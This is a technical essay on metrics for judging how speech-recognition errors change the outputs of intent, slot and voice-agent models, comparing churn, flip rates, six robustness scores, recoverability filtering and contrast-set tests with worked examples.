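Developers who replace a model with a new version also have to choose which changes to count when the new version's answer differs from the old one's.

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines "churn" as the share of inputs on which the old and new versions of a model disagree. If the old version is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, when the new version only corrects mistakes, or as high as 19%, when it corrects all of the old version's mistakes (10% of inputs) but makes new ones on another 9%. Cormier and colleagues want to avoid needless changes because they can disorient users and "follow-on system components", much as Kubis and colleagues argue about downstream modules. Their own models choose between two labels, so a change from one wrong answer to another (I→I) cannot occur in their experiments.

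With more than two labels, churn also includes changes from one incorrect answer to another (I→I). *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two versions' error rates, because when two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. Churn can be far lower than this limit. Two inaccurate models that make identical mistakes have no churn, so accuracy does not measure how many answers have changed.

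A narrower measure, the negative flip rate, counts only C→I. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, treats two wrong answers as consistent even if they differ. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* When they retrained the same model with a different random seed, 2.3% to 4.2% of all answers on four tasks went from right to wrong, although accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. A test of recognition errors avoids this source of variation because it keeps the trained model fixed.

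Dutta and colleagues count what they call flips, meaning C→I and I→C together. With the extended negative flip that Echterhoff and colleagues proposed, that makes four ways of choosing among the same three changes:

| Measure | C→I | I→I | I→C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate | counts | leaves out | leaves out |
| Extended negative flip | counts | counts | leaves out |
| Flips | counts | leaves out | counts |
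| Churn | counts | counts | counts |

Dutta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out I→I. The first is that users may care less about one wrong answer replacing another. Echterhoff and colleagues suppose the opposite, and neither group tested its view on users. The second is that when a model writes its answer freely, two wrong answers rarely match word for word, so nearly every repeated failure would count as a change.

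That objection applies to spoken commands with free-text slots, but not to intents, where the model picks from a fixed list and two wrong answers can easily be identical. Omitting I→I also lowers the counts noticeably. Dutta and colleagues found that including it would have raised their counts by 19% to 43% on three multiple-choice tests. In the six Whisper experiments by Kubis and colleagues, adding I→I to the other two kinds of change raises the total by 9% to 44%.

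## Turning changed answers into a robustness score

Five counts per model are awkward to compare, so most evaluations reduce them to one number, usually the model's accuracy on the recognised text minus its accuracy on the reference text.

### What a drop in accuracy hides

A model is right about the reference text in two of the five cases, unchanged correct and C→I. It is right about the recognised text in unchanged correct and I→C. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes the unchanged correct outcomes and leaves

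accuracy after − accuracy before = (I→C − C→I) / N

where N is the number of utterances and each arrow stands for the number of utterances with that change. Every I→C cancels one C→I, and I→I doesn't appear at all.

Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, are tested on 100 altered transcripts, meaning recognised texts that differ from their reference texts. Both models answer correctly on 80 of the reference texts and 72 of the transcripts.

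| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged correct | 72 | 66 |
| C→I | 8 | 14 |
| I→I | 0 | 10 |
| I→C | 0 | 6 |
| Unchanged wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Accuracy difference | −8 points | −8 points |

Recognition errors changed 8 of A's outcomes and 30 of B's. Fourteen requests that work when typed fail when spoken with B, compared with 8 with A. Suppose a programmer has written rules to repair the wrong outcomes each model returns for typed text. When the requests are spoken, those rules will still match all 20 of A's original wrong outcomes but only 4 of B's 20. Of B's other 16, 6 have become correct and 10 are now wrong in a way the rules don't cover.

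Equal accuracies can also lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. *The ICL Consistency Test* (2023), a test of whether language models answer consistently when a prompt changes in irrelevant ways, describes a hypothetical case in which a model has the same accuracy with two wordings of an instruction but gets different items right. A developer who saw only the accuracy might try to improve the model's ability at the task, when the problem is its sensitivity to wording.

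B's extra changes also make its 8-point drop less certain. When the same items are tested under two conditions, the noise in the difference depends on how many items switch between right and wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives the standard deviation per item as √p, where p is the share of items that switch, assuming the true difference is zero. For 100 transcripts, the standard error is then √(p/100), which is 2.8 points for A (p = 0.08) and 4.5 points for B (p = 0.20). An 8-point drop is nearly three standard errors for A, which is hard to attribute to chance, but less than two for B.

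Singh studied language models compressed to save memory, where gains and losses in correct answers largely cancelled out in the accuracy score. Across 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

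Gains and losses from recognition errors cancel out much less than that. In the six Whisper experiments by Kubis and colleagues, the number of changed outcomes was 1.4 to 1.6 times the net loss of correct ones. The models had mostly been right to begin with, so losses far outnumbered gains. For those models, the accuracy difference was a fair first guide to how much had changed. Cancellation should matter more when a developer compares two recognisers, since each will get some requests right that the other gets wrong.

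Dividing by all utterances also distorts the score, because N includes transcripts that match the reference text exactly. The intent model's net loss of 160 right answers is 5.4 percentage points over the 2,974 test utterances, but 13.9 points over the 1,150 that the recogniser altered. A better recogniser would lower the first figure even if the understanding model stayed just as fragile.

Averages remain common in tests of voice agents. *Talk2Agent* (2026), a benchmark of voice interfaces for agents built to work from text, ran 60 tasks three times each with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The mean execution score was 40.75% with the original text, 36.39% when the tasks were put into spoken form, and 24.20% with transcripts by the recogniser Parakeet. Part of the drop therefore came before any speech recognition. These averages don't show how many tasks the agent did worse on and how many it did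 better on. *Talk2Agent* also warns that its scores mix losses from the voice interface with planning failures, faults in the test environment and random variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues' main score is the same difference with the sign reversed, (H − R)/N, where H is the number of harmed pairs and R the number of rescued pairs. They solve much of the problem simply by publishing N, H and R beside the score. A reader could then tell A, with 8 harmed pairs and none rescued, from B, with 14 harmed and 6 rescued, but still couldn't see B's ten I→I changes.

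### Why differences in F-score are harder to read

For slots, and sometimes for intents, researchers report an F-score instead of accuracy. For any one label, a true positive (TP) is an utterance to which the model correctly gives that label. A false positive (FP) is one to which it gives the label wrongly, and a false negative (FN) is one that should have the label and doesn't get it. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), recall is TP/(TP + FN), and the F-score combines the two:

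F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In this example, a common intent, `SetAlarm`, has 40 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives. A rare intent, `SetReminder`, has 4, 1 and 1. Both have an F-score of 0.80. One recognition error then changes one outcome. In the two I→I rows below, the user had asked for a timer, so both labels are wrong.

| The one changed outcome | F for `SetAlarm` | F for `SetReminder` | Average |
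|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| I→I, from `SetAlarm` to `SetReminder` | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.768 |
| I→I, from `SetReminder` to `SetAlarm` | 0.792 | 0.889 | 0.840 |
| C→I, from `SetAlarm` to `SetReminder` | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

The two I→I changes differ only in direction, yet one lowers the average by 3.2 points and the other raises it by 4.0. The 3.2-point drop is almost as large as the drop from losing a right answer. `SetReminder` causes most of the swing because it has so few utterances that a single false positive changes its precision substantially.

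Kubis and colleagues describe how each type of change affects precision and recall. A change from a correct to an incorrect label (C→I) lowers the precision of both labels and the recall of the old one. A change from one incorrect label to another (I→I) raises the old label's precision and lowers the new one's. A change from an incorrect to a correct label (I→C) raises the precision of both labels and the recall of the new one. A difference in F-scores combines all these effects, weighted by how common each label is, and the individual changes can't be recovered from it.

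Pooling the counts over all labels before computing F (the micro-average) removes the effect of direction. For intents, though, each utterance has one label and the model returns one label, so the pooled F-score equals accuracy and I→I changes again have no effect on it.

### Six scores from three kinds of change

The scores that Kubis and colleagues propose use only the altered transcripts, so a perfect transcript neither helps nor hurts a model. C→I always counts as a failure. A tester can count I→I as a failure or leave it out, and can count I→C as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Two options for one and three for the other make six scores, each equal to successes divided by successes plus failures:

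| Score | Unchanged correct | Unchanged wrong | C→I | I→I | I→C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R123 | success | success | failure | failure | failure |
| R13 | success | left out | failure | left out | failure |
| R12 | success | success | failure | failure | left out |
| R1 | success | left out | failure | left out | left out |
| R123+ | success | success | failure | failure | success |
| R13+ | success | left out | failure | left out | success |

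(The digits stand for C→I, I→I and I→C in that order. A digit in a name means that the score includes that change, and the plus sign means that I→C counts as a success.)

In terms of the recorded values, the denominators are as follows:

- R123 and R123+ use every utterance with h(s) ≠ r(s).
- R12 uses the same utterances except those with b(s) ≠ e(s) and a(s) = e(s).
- R13 and R13+ use the altered utterances with b(s) = e(s) or a(s) = e(s).
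- R1 uses the altered utterances with b(s) = e(s).

For the four scores without a plus sign, the numerator is the number of utterances counted in the denominator that have a(s) = b(s). For the two plus scores, the numerator also includes those with a(s) = e(s).

Which score fits depends on what happens to the outcome next. Kubis and colleagues consider R13+ sufficient for testing an NLU model in isolation, where nothing downstream can break. They suggest R123+ when the downstream modules behave properly given a correct outcome but may misbehave when one wrong outcome replaces another. If those modules rely on the NLU outcome whether it is right or wrong, which they describe as common in industry, even a correction can upset something, and they prefer R123. (R123 is one minus churn, computed over the altered transcripts.)

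R12 is for a model that feeds a module built to repair wrong outcomes, like the rule that turned reminders without a message into alarms. Counting an unchanged wrong outcome as a success makes sense there because the rule still repairs it, and I→C doesn't help the user because the request already worked.

R13 suits an assistant that must treat typed and spoken requests alike. R123 suits the same kind of assistant when I→I changes could also disturb later modules.

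R1 is the share of correct answers that remain correct after speech recognition errors. Huang and colleagues used the same calculation for semantic parsers and called it robust accuracy. Kubis and colleagues intend R1 for tracking regressions in a combined recogniser and NLU model across new versions of the recogniser. Tests of recent voice agents also identify cases where a correct answer becomes wrong. For example, Laskar and colleagues isolate the requests for which a model makes the correct tool call from text but fails on the corresponding audio.

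### The scores for one intent model

The intent model with FastSpeech can be used to check the definitions. Its five counts, partly reconstructed from the published scores, are 849 unchanged correct, 73 unchanged wrong, 176 C→I, 36 I→I and 16 I→C, for a total of 1,150.

The reconstruction needs only R123 and R1, so the other four scores serve as a test:

| Score | Calculation | Result | Published |
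|---|---|---|---|
| R123 | (849 + 73) / 1,150 | 0.8017 | 0.8017 |
| R13 | 849 / (849 + 176 + 16) | 0.8156 | 0.8156 |
| R12 | (849 + 73) / (849 + 73 + 176 + 36) | 0.8131 | 0.8131 |
| R1 | 849 / (849 + 176) | 0.8283 | 0.8283 |
| R123+ | (849 + 73 + 16) / 1,150 | 0.8157 | 0.8157 |
| R13+ | (849 + 16) / (849 + 176 + 16) | 0.8309 | 0.8309 |

All six agree, and the total has some independent support. To check the quality of the synthetic speech, Kubis and colleagues gave an annotator a random 10% of the prompts that FastSpeech and Whisper had altered, a sample of 115.

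The lowest and highest scores for this model are less than three points apart, so a developer would reach much the same conclusion with any of them. For the slot model with FastSpeech, the range is wider, from 0.339 to 0.420, because I→I changes are far more common there. Across the six Whisper experiments (three models, two synthesisers), the results rank in the same order on every score. This is some evidence that the choice of score matters less in practice than one would expect from the definitions, though the experiments compare different tasks and synthesisers rather than competing models for one task. The margins between results still depend on the score. The domain model with FastSpeech leads the intent model with Tacotron by 1.3 points on R123 but by less than 0.1 on R13+.

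The choice of denominator can affect a robustness score more than the choice of which changes to penalise. The intent model lost 176 right answers, which is 17.2% of the altered transcripts it had been right about before the alteration (one minus R1), 15.3% of all altered transcripts, and 5.9% of the whole test set. The negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all samples, and so does the version that Xie and colleagues use for language models. Dividing by all samples makes a model that was often wrong to begin with look more robust, because it had fewer right answers to lose.

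### Where the definitions give odd results

Models A and B, with their identical drop in accuracy, come out as follows:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R123 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| R13 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| R12 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| R1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| R123+ | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| R13+ | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Every score separates the two models, which the accuracy difference could not do, but none of them would expose a model that ignores its input. An agent that never calls a tool has the same outcome before and after every recognition error, so it scores 1 on all six. It only has to be right at least once, for instance about a request that needs no tool, because otherwise R13, R1 and R13+ have denominators of zero. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) raises the same objection to consistency in classifiers generally. A classifier that always predicts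 one class is completely consistent, yet its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes, which would be 1.7% with 60 intents.

Nobody would ship such an agent, but a milder form of the problem is more likely to mislead someone. When a model uses less of the sentence, recognition errors have fewer ways to change its answer. On the same 1,150 altered transcripts, R123 was 0.86 for domains, 0.80 for intents and 0.34 for slots. Much of that spread presumably reflects how much detail each answer contains. If two models both return slots, the one that skips unusual names more often may get a better robustness score for doing so.

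Counting only answers that are right both times closes this loophole. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define robustness this way in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, a study of language models that judge other models' answers. They argue that a consistently wrong judge is no more fit for use than an unstable one. For altered transcripts, the equivalent score is the share of all outcomes that are correct and unchanged. This score is 0.72 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.74 for the intent model with FastSpeech. The agent that never calls a tool scores only the share of requests that needed no tool.

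However, this stricter score depends heavily on plain accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) proposes judging a model's consistency against what an equally accurate model could achieve. A and B each get 80 of 100 reference texts and 72 of the transcripts right, so each must get between 52 and 72 requests right both times. A reaches the maximum of 72, while B gets 66. The strict score also equals R1 multiplied by the accuracy on the reference texts, so readers can calculate it from those two numbers.

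R13 and R1 leave out I→I changes because the answer was wrong anyway, but they also leave out every utterance whose wrong answer stayed the same. Model A has no I→I changes, yet its score falls from 0.92 on R123 to 0.90 on R13 because R13 excludes its 20 stable wrong answers. If the score removed only I→I changes, it would stay at 0.92. For the intent model with FastSpeech, that score would be 922/1,114, or 0.83, compared with 0.82 on R13.

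The definition is defensible, because if swapping one wrong answer for another makes no difference, repeating a wrong answer deserves no credit either. But it means that moving from R123 to R13 makes two changes at once, so the gap between the scores does not measure the effect of I→I alone. It also means that R13+, which Kubis and colleagues describe as one of the more permissive scores, can be lower than R123, as it is for A.

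R123+ counts I→C as a success, but it also counts an unchanged wrong answer as one, so correcting a wrong answer doesn't raise the score. If one of A's 20 wrong answers became correct, its R123+ would stay at 0.92. The score would be lower if the correction were instead counted as a failure or left out. The same correction would raise A's R13+ slightly, from 72/80 to 73/81.

Kubis and colleagues call R13+ the counterpart of the accuracy difference. In one sense this is right, since both treat I→C as good and ignore I→I. But A and B have the same accuracy difference and score 0.90 and 0.84. Rearranging the definition explains why:

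R13+ = correct after / correct before or after

Both models are correct on 72 transcripts. A was right at least once on 80 requests and B on 86, because B's 6 corrections are requests it had got wrong before. Those corrections increase the denominator as well as the numerator, so they can't cancel B's 14 losses as they do in the accuracy difference. The ratio that corresponds to the accuracy difference is the number correct after divided by the number correct before, which is 72/80, or 0.90, for both models. R13+ distinguishes the two models, which is arguably an improvement, but neither measure should be converted into the other.

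R1 can also mislead when it is used to track new versions of a recogniser. Kubis and colleagues describe it as tracking the volume of utterances that become wrong, but it is a rate among altered transcripts, and the number of those changes with the recogniser. Their slot results show that R1 can change while the volume barely does, although in that case the synthesiser changed, not the recogniser. The model lost 507 right answers with FastSpeech and 509 with Tacotron, and its pooled F-score fell from 0.80 to 0.61 both times. R1 was 0.40 with FastSpeech and 0.44 with Tacotron because the Tacotron transcripts included more altered utterances that the model had originally got right (about 906 against 848).

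Upgrading the recogniser could lower R1 even when the upgrade is an improvement. If a new recogniser stops writing "10" for "ten" but still mishears names, the harmless alterations disappear from the denominator and the harmful ones stay, so R1 falls although no user is worse off. Anyone using R1 to judge an upgrade should also report the number of C→I changes out of all test utterances. The denominator can also differ between two NLU models given identical transcripts, because it includes only the utterances that the model being scored originally got right.

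### Which numbers to report together

R1 and R123 can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two more models each get 80 of 100 reference texts right. Model C loses 10 of those right answers and repeats all 20 of its wrong ones. Model D loses only 8, but replaces 12 of its wrong answers with different wrong ones. D scores higher on R1 (0.90 against 0.875), but C scores higher on R123 (0.90 against 0.80). D is the better choice for a developer who needs the most spoken requests to work, while C may suit one whose other software depends on stable outcomes. Publishing both scores lets developers use the one that fits their needs.

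Neither score would penalize the agent that never calls a tool, so accuracy has to be reported with them. Kubis and colleagues themselves ranked the entries in their competition by the share of commands they got entirely right, and a model that always gives the same answer would do badly on that measure.

A complete report therefore needs five numbers: how many transcripts the recogniser altered, the model's accuracy on the reference texts of those utterances, its accuracy on the altered transcripts, R1 and R123. These numbers determine the count for each of the five cases. For model B, they are 100, 80%, 72%, 0.825 and 0.70. Multiplying 80 by 0.825 gives 66 correct answers that stayed the same, so the other 14 are C→I. The model answered 72 altered transcripts correctly, 6 more than those 66, so 6 are I→C. An R123 of 0.70 means that 70 answers stayed the same, so 4 of them were wrong both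 times. The remaining 10 utterances are I→I.

With those counts, a reader can calculate the other four scores, or a different one that suits their own downstream modules. Papers should also report the total number of test utterances, so that the reader can work out how much the recogniser lowers accuracy overall. Publishing the five counts directly would be even simpler. For compressed models, Singh asks researchers to release the result for every item. Doing the same for voice commands would also show which wrong outcome replaced which, and whether a downstream rule would have repaired it.

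## When the recognised text means something else

All six robustness scores keep the expected outcome e(s) fixed when the recogniser changes the text. If a user asks for 22 degrees, the recogniser writes "32" and the model returns `set_temp(32)`, the scores record a C→I change. This is a fair assessment of the assistant as a whole, because the user's request failed. But the NLU model interpreted its input correctly, so a developer will find no error in it to fix.

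### Three things a score might judge

Let t(s) be the outcome given by a literal reading of the recognised text. In each row below, the user said "set the temperature to 22", so e(s) is `set_temp(22)`.

| Recognised text | t(s) | Best response from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| set a temperature to 22 | `set_temp(22)` | `set_temp(22)` |
| set the temperature to twenty too | unclear | `set_temp(22)` |
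| set the temperature to 32 | `set_temp(32)` | `set_temp(32)` |
| set the temperature to | no value given | ask which temperature |

Scoring the NLU model alone would mean comparing a(s) with t(s). Kubis and colleagues compare a(s) with e(s), which scores the recogniser and the model together. The last column gives a third standard, the best that any model could do from that transcript.

It may seem odd that the best response to "32" is the wrong temperature. Suppose a recogniser outputs "set the temperature to 32" a hundred times, and that 90 of those users said 32 and 10 said 22. A model that sees only the text can't tell the two groups apart, so it does best by returning 32 and being right 90 times. In general, the highest accuracy that any such model can reach is

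ceiling = E over h of max over z of P(e(s) = z | h(s) = h)

For each transcript h, the model picks the outcome z that users who produced that transcript most often wanted.

A model that returned 22 for this transcript would get ten requests right and 90 wrong. It would still get the better robustness score, because the score uses only altered transcripts and so leaves out the 90 requests that the recogniser transcribed perfectly.

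The ceiling also depends on what other information the model has. If the thermostat's maximum is 30 degrees, a model given that limit can detect that "32" is probably a mistake, though not necessarily that the user said 22. A request is recoverable if a competent reader with the same transcript and context as the model could work out what the user asked for.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that recoverability varies a lot even within one kind of error. Their agent handled 82% of the reference texts in the full dataset correctly, and only 51 of the 210 requests with an edited number went from right to wrong. If all the edits had been like "22" to "32", an agent that read the text literally would have failed on nearly every request it had previously got right. Presumably many of the edits left the correct value recoverable, as "twenty too" does.

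Some testers already judge the model and the whole system separately. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) ran 12 voice agents through simulated customer calls. Its faithfulness measure checks whether an agent's actions follow from its instructions, the tool results and what the user said. For a cascade, it judges the actions against the transcript that the language model read. For a model that takes audio directly, it uses what the user meant to say, because understanding the audio is part of that model's job. A separate measure, task completion, compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so a misheard booking code counts against any system.

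The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders, so a single score can't replace both. A cascade built on GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 for faithfulness and 0.61 for task completion, while one built on Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.46 and 0.74. These scores don't show which cascade had the worse recogniser, since an agent also loses faithfulness points for misstating a fee or breaking a policy.

### Models that change too easily and models that don't change enough

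Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, named two opposite faults. A model is over-sensitive if its response changes when the meaning of the input stays the same, and over-stable if its response stays the same when the meaning changes. Most robustness tests measure only over-sensitivity.

Niu and Bansal tested for over-stability by negating verbs ("I want some coffee" became "I don't want some coffee") or swapping words for their opposites ("install" became "uninstall"). Two models that wrote technical-support replies scored about the same before and after these edits when their output was compared with the replies to the original messages. Niu and Bansal concluded that the models were ignoring the change in meaning. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the original scores were tiny (about 6 out of 100 for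 technical verbs) and the wording of one model's replies changed about as much after a negation as after a random swap of neighbouring words.

In Niu and Bansal's other, clearer example, two bots each hold a private list and talk to find the one entry they share. The bots succeeded 94% of the time with the original words and 95% of the time when every word except the names of entities was replaced with a random one, so they had not been using the rest of the sentence.

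For recognition errors, the two faults look like this:

| | Outcome stays the same | Outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text means the same ("the" to "a") | stable, as it should be | over-sensitive |
| Text means something else ("22" to "32") | over-stable | follows the text |

Anyone judging the NLU model alone wants the top-left and bottom-right cells. R123 rewards the whole left column, including over-stability.

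The constant-answer objection applies to a model that ignores its whole input, but a model can gain the same advantage by ignoring one kind of word. In a set of 100 altered transcripts of temperature requests, for example, suppose the recogniser got the number wrong in 80 and made a harmless change in the other 20. One model copies the number from the transcript into the command. Another correctly identifies the request as setting the temperature but always sets it to 22, which 30 of the 100 users asked for.

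| | Reads numbers | Ignores numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the reference texts | 100% | 30% |
| Accuracy on the recognised texts | 20% | 30% |
| R123 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| R1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Share correct and unchanged | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The model that ignores numbers scores better on every measure except those on the reference texts. It even scores better on the strict share of outcomes that are correct and unchanged, where this kind of model usually does worse. The example is contrived, because few recognisers would get the number wrong in four out of five altered transcripts. But a test set that concentrates on difficult numbers could come close to that rate, and a real model might ignore only unusual numbers, which would be harder to notice.

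### Tests in which the answer should change

Testers can catch over-stability by deliberately changing a text's meaning and checking that the outcome changes too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language models that includes two tests comparing a model's answers before and after an edit. An invariance test uses an edit that should leave the answer unchanged, while a directional expectation test uses one that should change the answer in a known way, or at least not push it in the wrong direction.

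The same edit can belong to either test, depending on the task. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't affect whether the tweet is positive, so this is an invariance test for a sentiment model. Changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of two matching questions about population gives them different meanings, so this is a directional test for a model that detects duplicate questions. At the time, Google's commercial sentiment model changed its answer in 20.8% of the tests that switched locations, and a duplicate detector based on the language model BERT failed 35.1% of the tests that changed a name in only one question.

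In a thermostat command, changing "the" to "a" is an invariance test. Changing "22" to "32" is a directional test with a precise target, since the intent should stay the same and the value should become 32. Both tests evaluate the NLU model alone and need no audio.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose a more demanding version. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to one original test item, which experts have edited in small ways that usually change the correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right:

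consistent on C(x) if m(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

Here x is the original input, C(x) is its contrast set, m(x′) is the model's answer to an edited input and y′ is the correct answer to it. A contrast set for the thermostat request could contain "set the temperature to 32", "set the volume to 22" and "don't set the temperature to 22". The model that ignores numbers would fail on the first.

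Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because an adversarial edit changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. They found that about a person-week of work could produce roughly 1,000 good items, though the effort varied greatly between datasets. They doubt that software can do much of this work, since reliably changing the correct answer usually takes a model that can already perform the task. Numbers in commands are an exception, because the annotation marks which words fill the slot and a script can replace those words and the slot value together, but a person would still need to edit negations.

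Failing a contrast set reveals a fault, but passing one doesn't prove that the model is sound, since nobody can write every possible edit.

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) goes further and builds the change in meaning into the definition of robustness. Under this definition, a sentiment model is robust to negation if its accuracy falls by no more than a small margin τ when reviews are negated, with the correct label reversed wherever the negation reverses the sentiment. A model that kept its original answers would fail. This is a good standard for an NLU model, but applied to recognition errors it would count `set_temp(32)` as a success even though the command overheats the user's room. A voice assistant needs both this kind of test and one that keeps the speaker's request as the target.

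### Keeping the speaker's request as the target

The simplest fix is to leave e(s) unchanged and treat the result as a joint score for the recogniser and the NLU model. This needs no new annotations and measures what users care about.

The tester can no longer tell why a score is low. The model may be fragile, or the recogniser may have destroyed information that no model could restore. The highest achievable score is below 100%, but no one can say by how much.

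Recognition errors do not explain all failures either. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of direct-audio systems whose failures under noise and other voice conditions came from mishearing and, in substantial part, from the agent's behaviour.

### Removing requests that nobody could recover

A tester who wants to judge the NLU model can instead remove the transcripts from which the request is unrecoverable. If q is the share of altered transcripts that are recoverable, then

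accuracy = q × accuracy on recoverable transcripts + (1 − q) × accuracy on the rest

For the model that reads numbers, q is 0.2. It gets all the recoverable transcripts right and no others, so it scores 20%, and the recogniser is now clearly the cause of its errors.

Reporting only the filtered score would hide how often users get the wrong action, because filtering removes many of the most damaging errors. The filtered score also doesn't distinguish the model that ignores numbers from the other model, because both have an R1 of 1.00 on the 20 remaining transcripts. The tester still needs accuracy on the reference texts or a contrast set.

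Someone also has to decide which transcripts to remove. Kubis and colleagues had an annotator check a sample of altered transcripts by judging whether the correct text or the altered one was closer to the synthetic recording. That tests the speech, but it doesn't show whether a reader could recover the request from the altered text, since the correct text can be closer to the recording either way.

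La Malfa and Kwiatkowska imagine an ideal oracle that solves every valid input and rejects the rest, such as a risotto recipe given to a model that classifies film reviews. This oracle might reject "set the temperature to" because the value is missing. It would accept "set the temperature to 32" even if the user said something else, because the request is valid. To catch that error, a judge must also see the reference text.

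In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) used a language model as such a judge. They rewrote benchmark questions in maths, coding and general knowledge to resemble typed or dictated text, and gave both versions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the most damaging rewrite, a language model put each question into casual speech and then condensed it into textbook wording, as some dictation tools do. Accuracy fell by 24.1% relative to the original questions. The judge found that 73% of these rewrites kept the original meaning, and on those the loss was 14.9%.

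Most other losses changed little. The loss from casual speech without compression fell from 7.4% to 7.0%, and the loss from hitting a neighbouring key fell from 5.0% to 4.6%. Over a third of the apparent harm from compression seems to have come from items whose meaning had changed, although the questions that kept their meaning after compression may also have been easier.

These figures warrant some caution. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the rewrites and judged them. When the researchers read 20 casual-speech items that the judge had passed but one model had then got wrong, they found that 3 had changed in meaning. It is also hard to explain why moving the question ahead of the facts lowered scores by 3.0% before filtering and 23.3% after it, since reordering shouldn't change the question's meaning. The study used no audio, so it demonstrates a way to filter but doesn't estimate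 how many real recognition errors are unrecoverable.

The judge's instructions would also need to change for speech. Hu and colleagues asked whether the two texts posed the same problem. But if "wake me at seven" becomes "week me at seven", the literal meaning is lost while the request is still obvious. A strict judge might remove this example, even though it fairly tests whether the model can understand a request despite a recognition error. For a voice assistant, the judge should decide whether a reader could still work out the request.

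### Letting the model ask

When the recogniser drops the number, the sensible response is to ask which temperature the user wants. Most single-utterance tests give no credit for this. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, for instance, the original call remains the target, so an agent that asks a question gets the same mark as one that invents a temperature. Niu and Bansal's over-stability tests were more lenient, and even a reply such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" would count as a proper change.

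Whether the model ought to ask depends on the stakes as well as on the transcript. Let p be the probability that the literal reading is what the user wanted. If the user's reply will settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action > cost of asking

In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 users whose request was recognised as "32" had said 22. Asking the user to confirm makes sense only if a wrong temperature is more than ten times as bad as an extra question. It probably isn't, though a wrong payment probably would be. *Voice Agents* describes a customer-service product, Yuma Voice AI, whose agent gets spoken confirmation before operations such as address changes and refunds. That description comes from the vendor and isn't evidence that the confirmations catch recognition errors.

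One way to score a clarifying question is to count it as correct when the transcript is unrecoverable and as a failure otherwise. This requires a recoverability label for every transcript. It also gives credit for asking about "32", because the request is unrecoverable, even though nothing in the text gives the model a reason to ask. A model could earn that credit by querying every number.

A before-and-after test can expose this habit without any labels. If asking a question is recorded as a separate outcome, R123 would fail a model that acts correctly on the reference text and asks only after the recognition error, which adds a turn for the user. It would pass a model that asks both times, even though that model would have asked without the error. This is backwards for most products, so testers should report the number of questions before and after the error separately.

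The right response can also be to do nothing, for example when the user is talking to someone else in the room. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), another survey, argues that a test needs a rule for when the agent may act and a record showing that nothing changed when the agent should not have acted. Laskar and colleagues found that voice agents make mistakes about whether to call a tool, as well as which tool to call.

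The most realistic option is to let the conversation continue and score how it ends. In the tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, a simulated caller can answer the agent's questions, so the agent can check a doubtful booking code and still complete the task. Agents that stall or repeat themselves score lower on a separate measure of conversation progress, which discourages needless questions.

This takes much more work than scoring one utterance. The simulated caller can make mistakes, so the researchers had to rerun 12% of the conversations across four systems. The agents also behaved differently between attempts at the same scenario, which was the largest source of variation in the scores. A tester who runs one conversation from the reference text and another from the recognised text would therefore need to repeat both several times before attributing a difference to the recogniser.

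## How serious a change is and which words cause it

The robustness scores count every changed outcome as one failure, whether the command misspells a friend's name, overheats the room, or has one wrong slot out of four. A developer deciding what to fix also needs to know how much damage each change does and which misheard words cause it.

### Why slot models score so low

In the Whisper experiments by Kubis and colleagues, the intent models scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on the six robustness scores, while the slot models scored between 0.34 and 0.45. An utterance has one intent label but can have several slots, and under the strict rule, a change to any slot value makes the whole utterance count as a failure. If each slot independently has an 80% chance of being unchanged by recognition errors, the probability that all k slots are unchanged is 0.8ᵏ, which is 64% for two slots and 41% for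 four.

That can't be the whole explanation, because most of these utterances have few slots to lose. The MASSIVE test set builds on SLURP, a collection of spoken commands to a home assistant. *SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.95 slots per sentence in the collection's test portion.

Scoring the slots one at a time doesn't make the loss look much smaller. With FastSpeech, the F-score, which includes credit for each correct slot, fell from 0.80 to 0.61 over the whole test set. Whisper had altered only 39% of the transcripts, so if they held 39% of the slots, their F-score fell by nearly 50 points (somewhat less if they held more). By comparison, the proportion of altered transcripts with every slot right fell by 42 points, from 74% to 32%.

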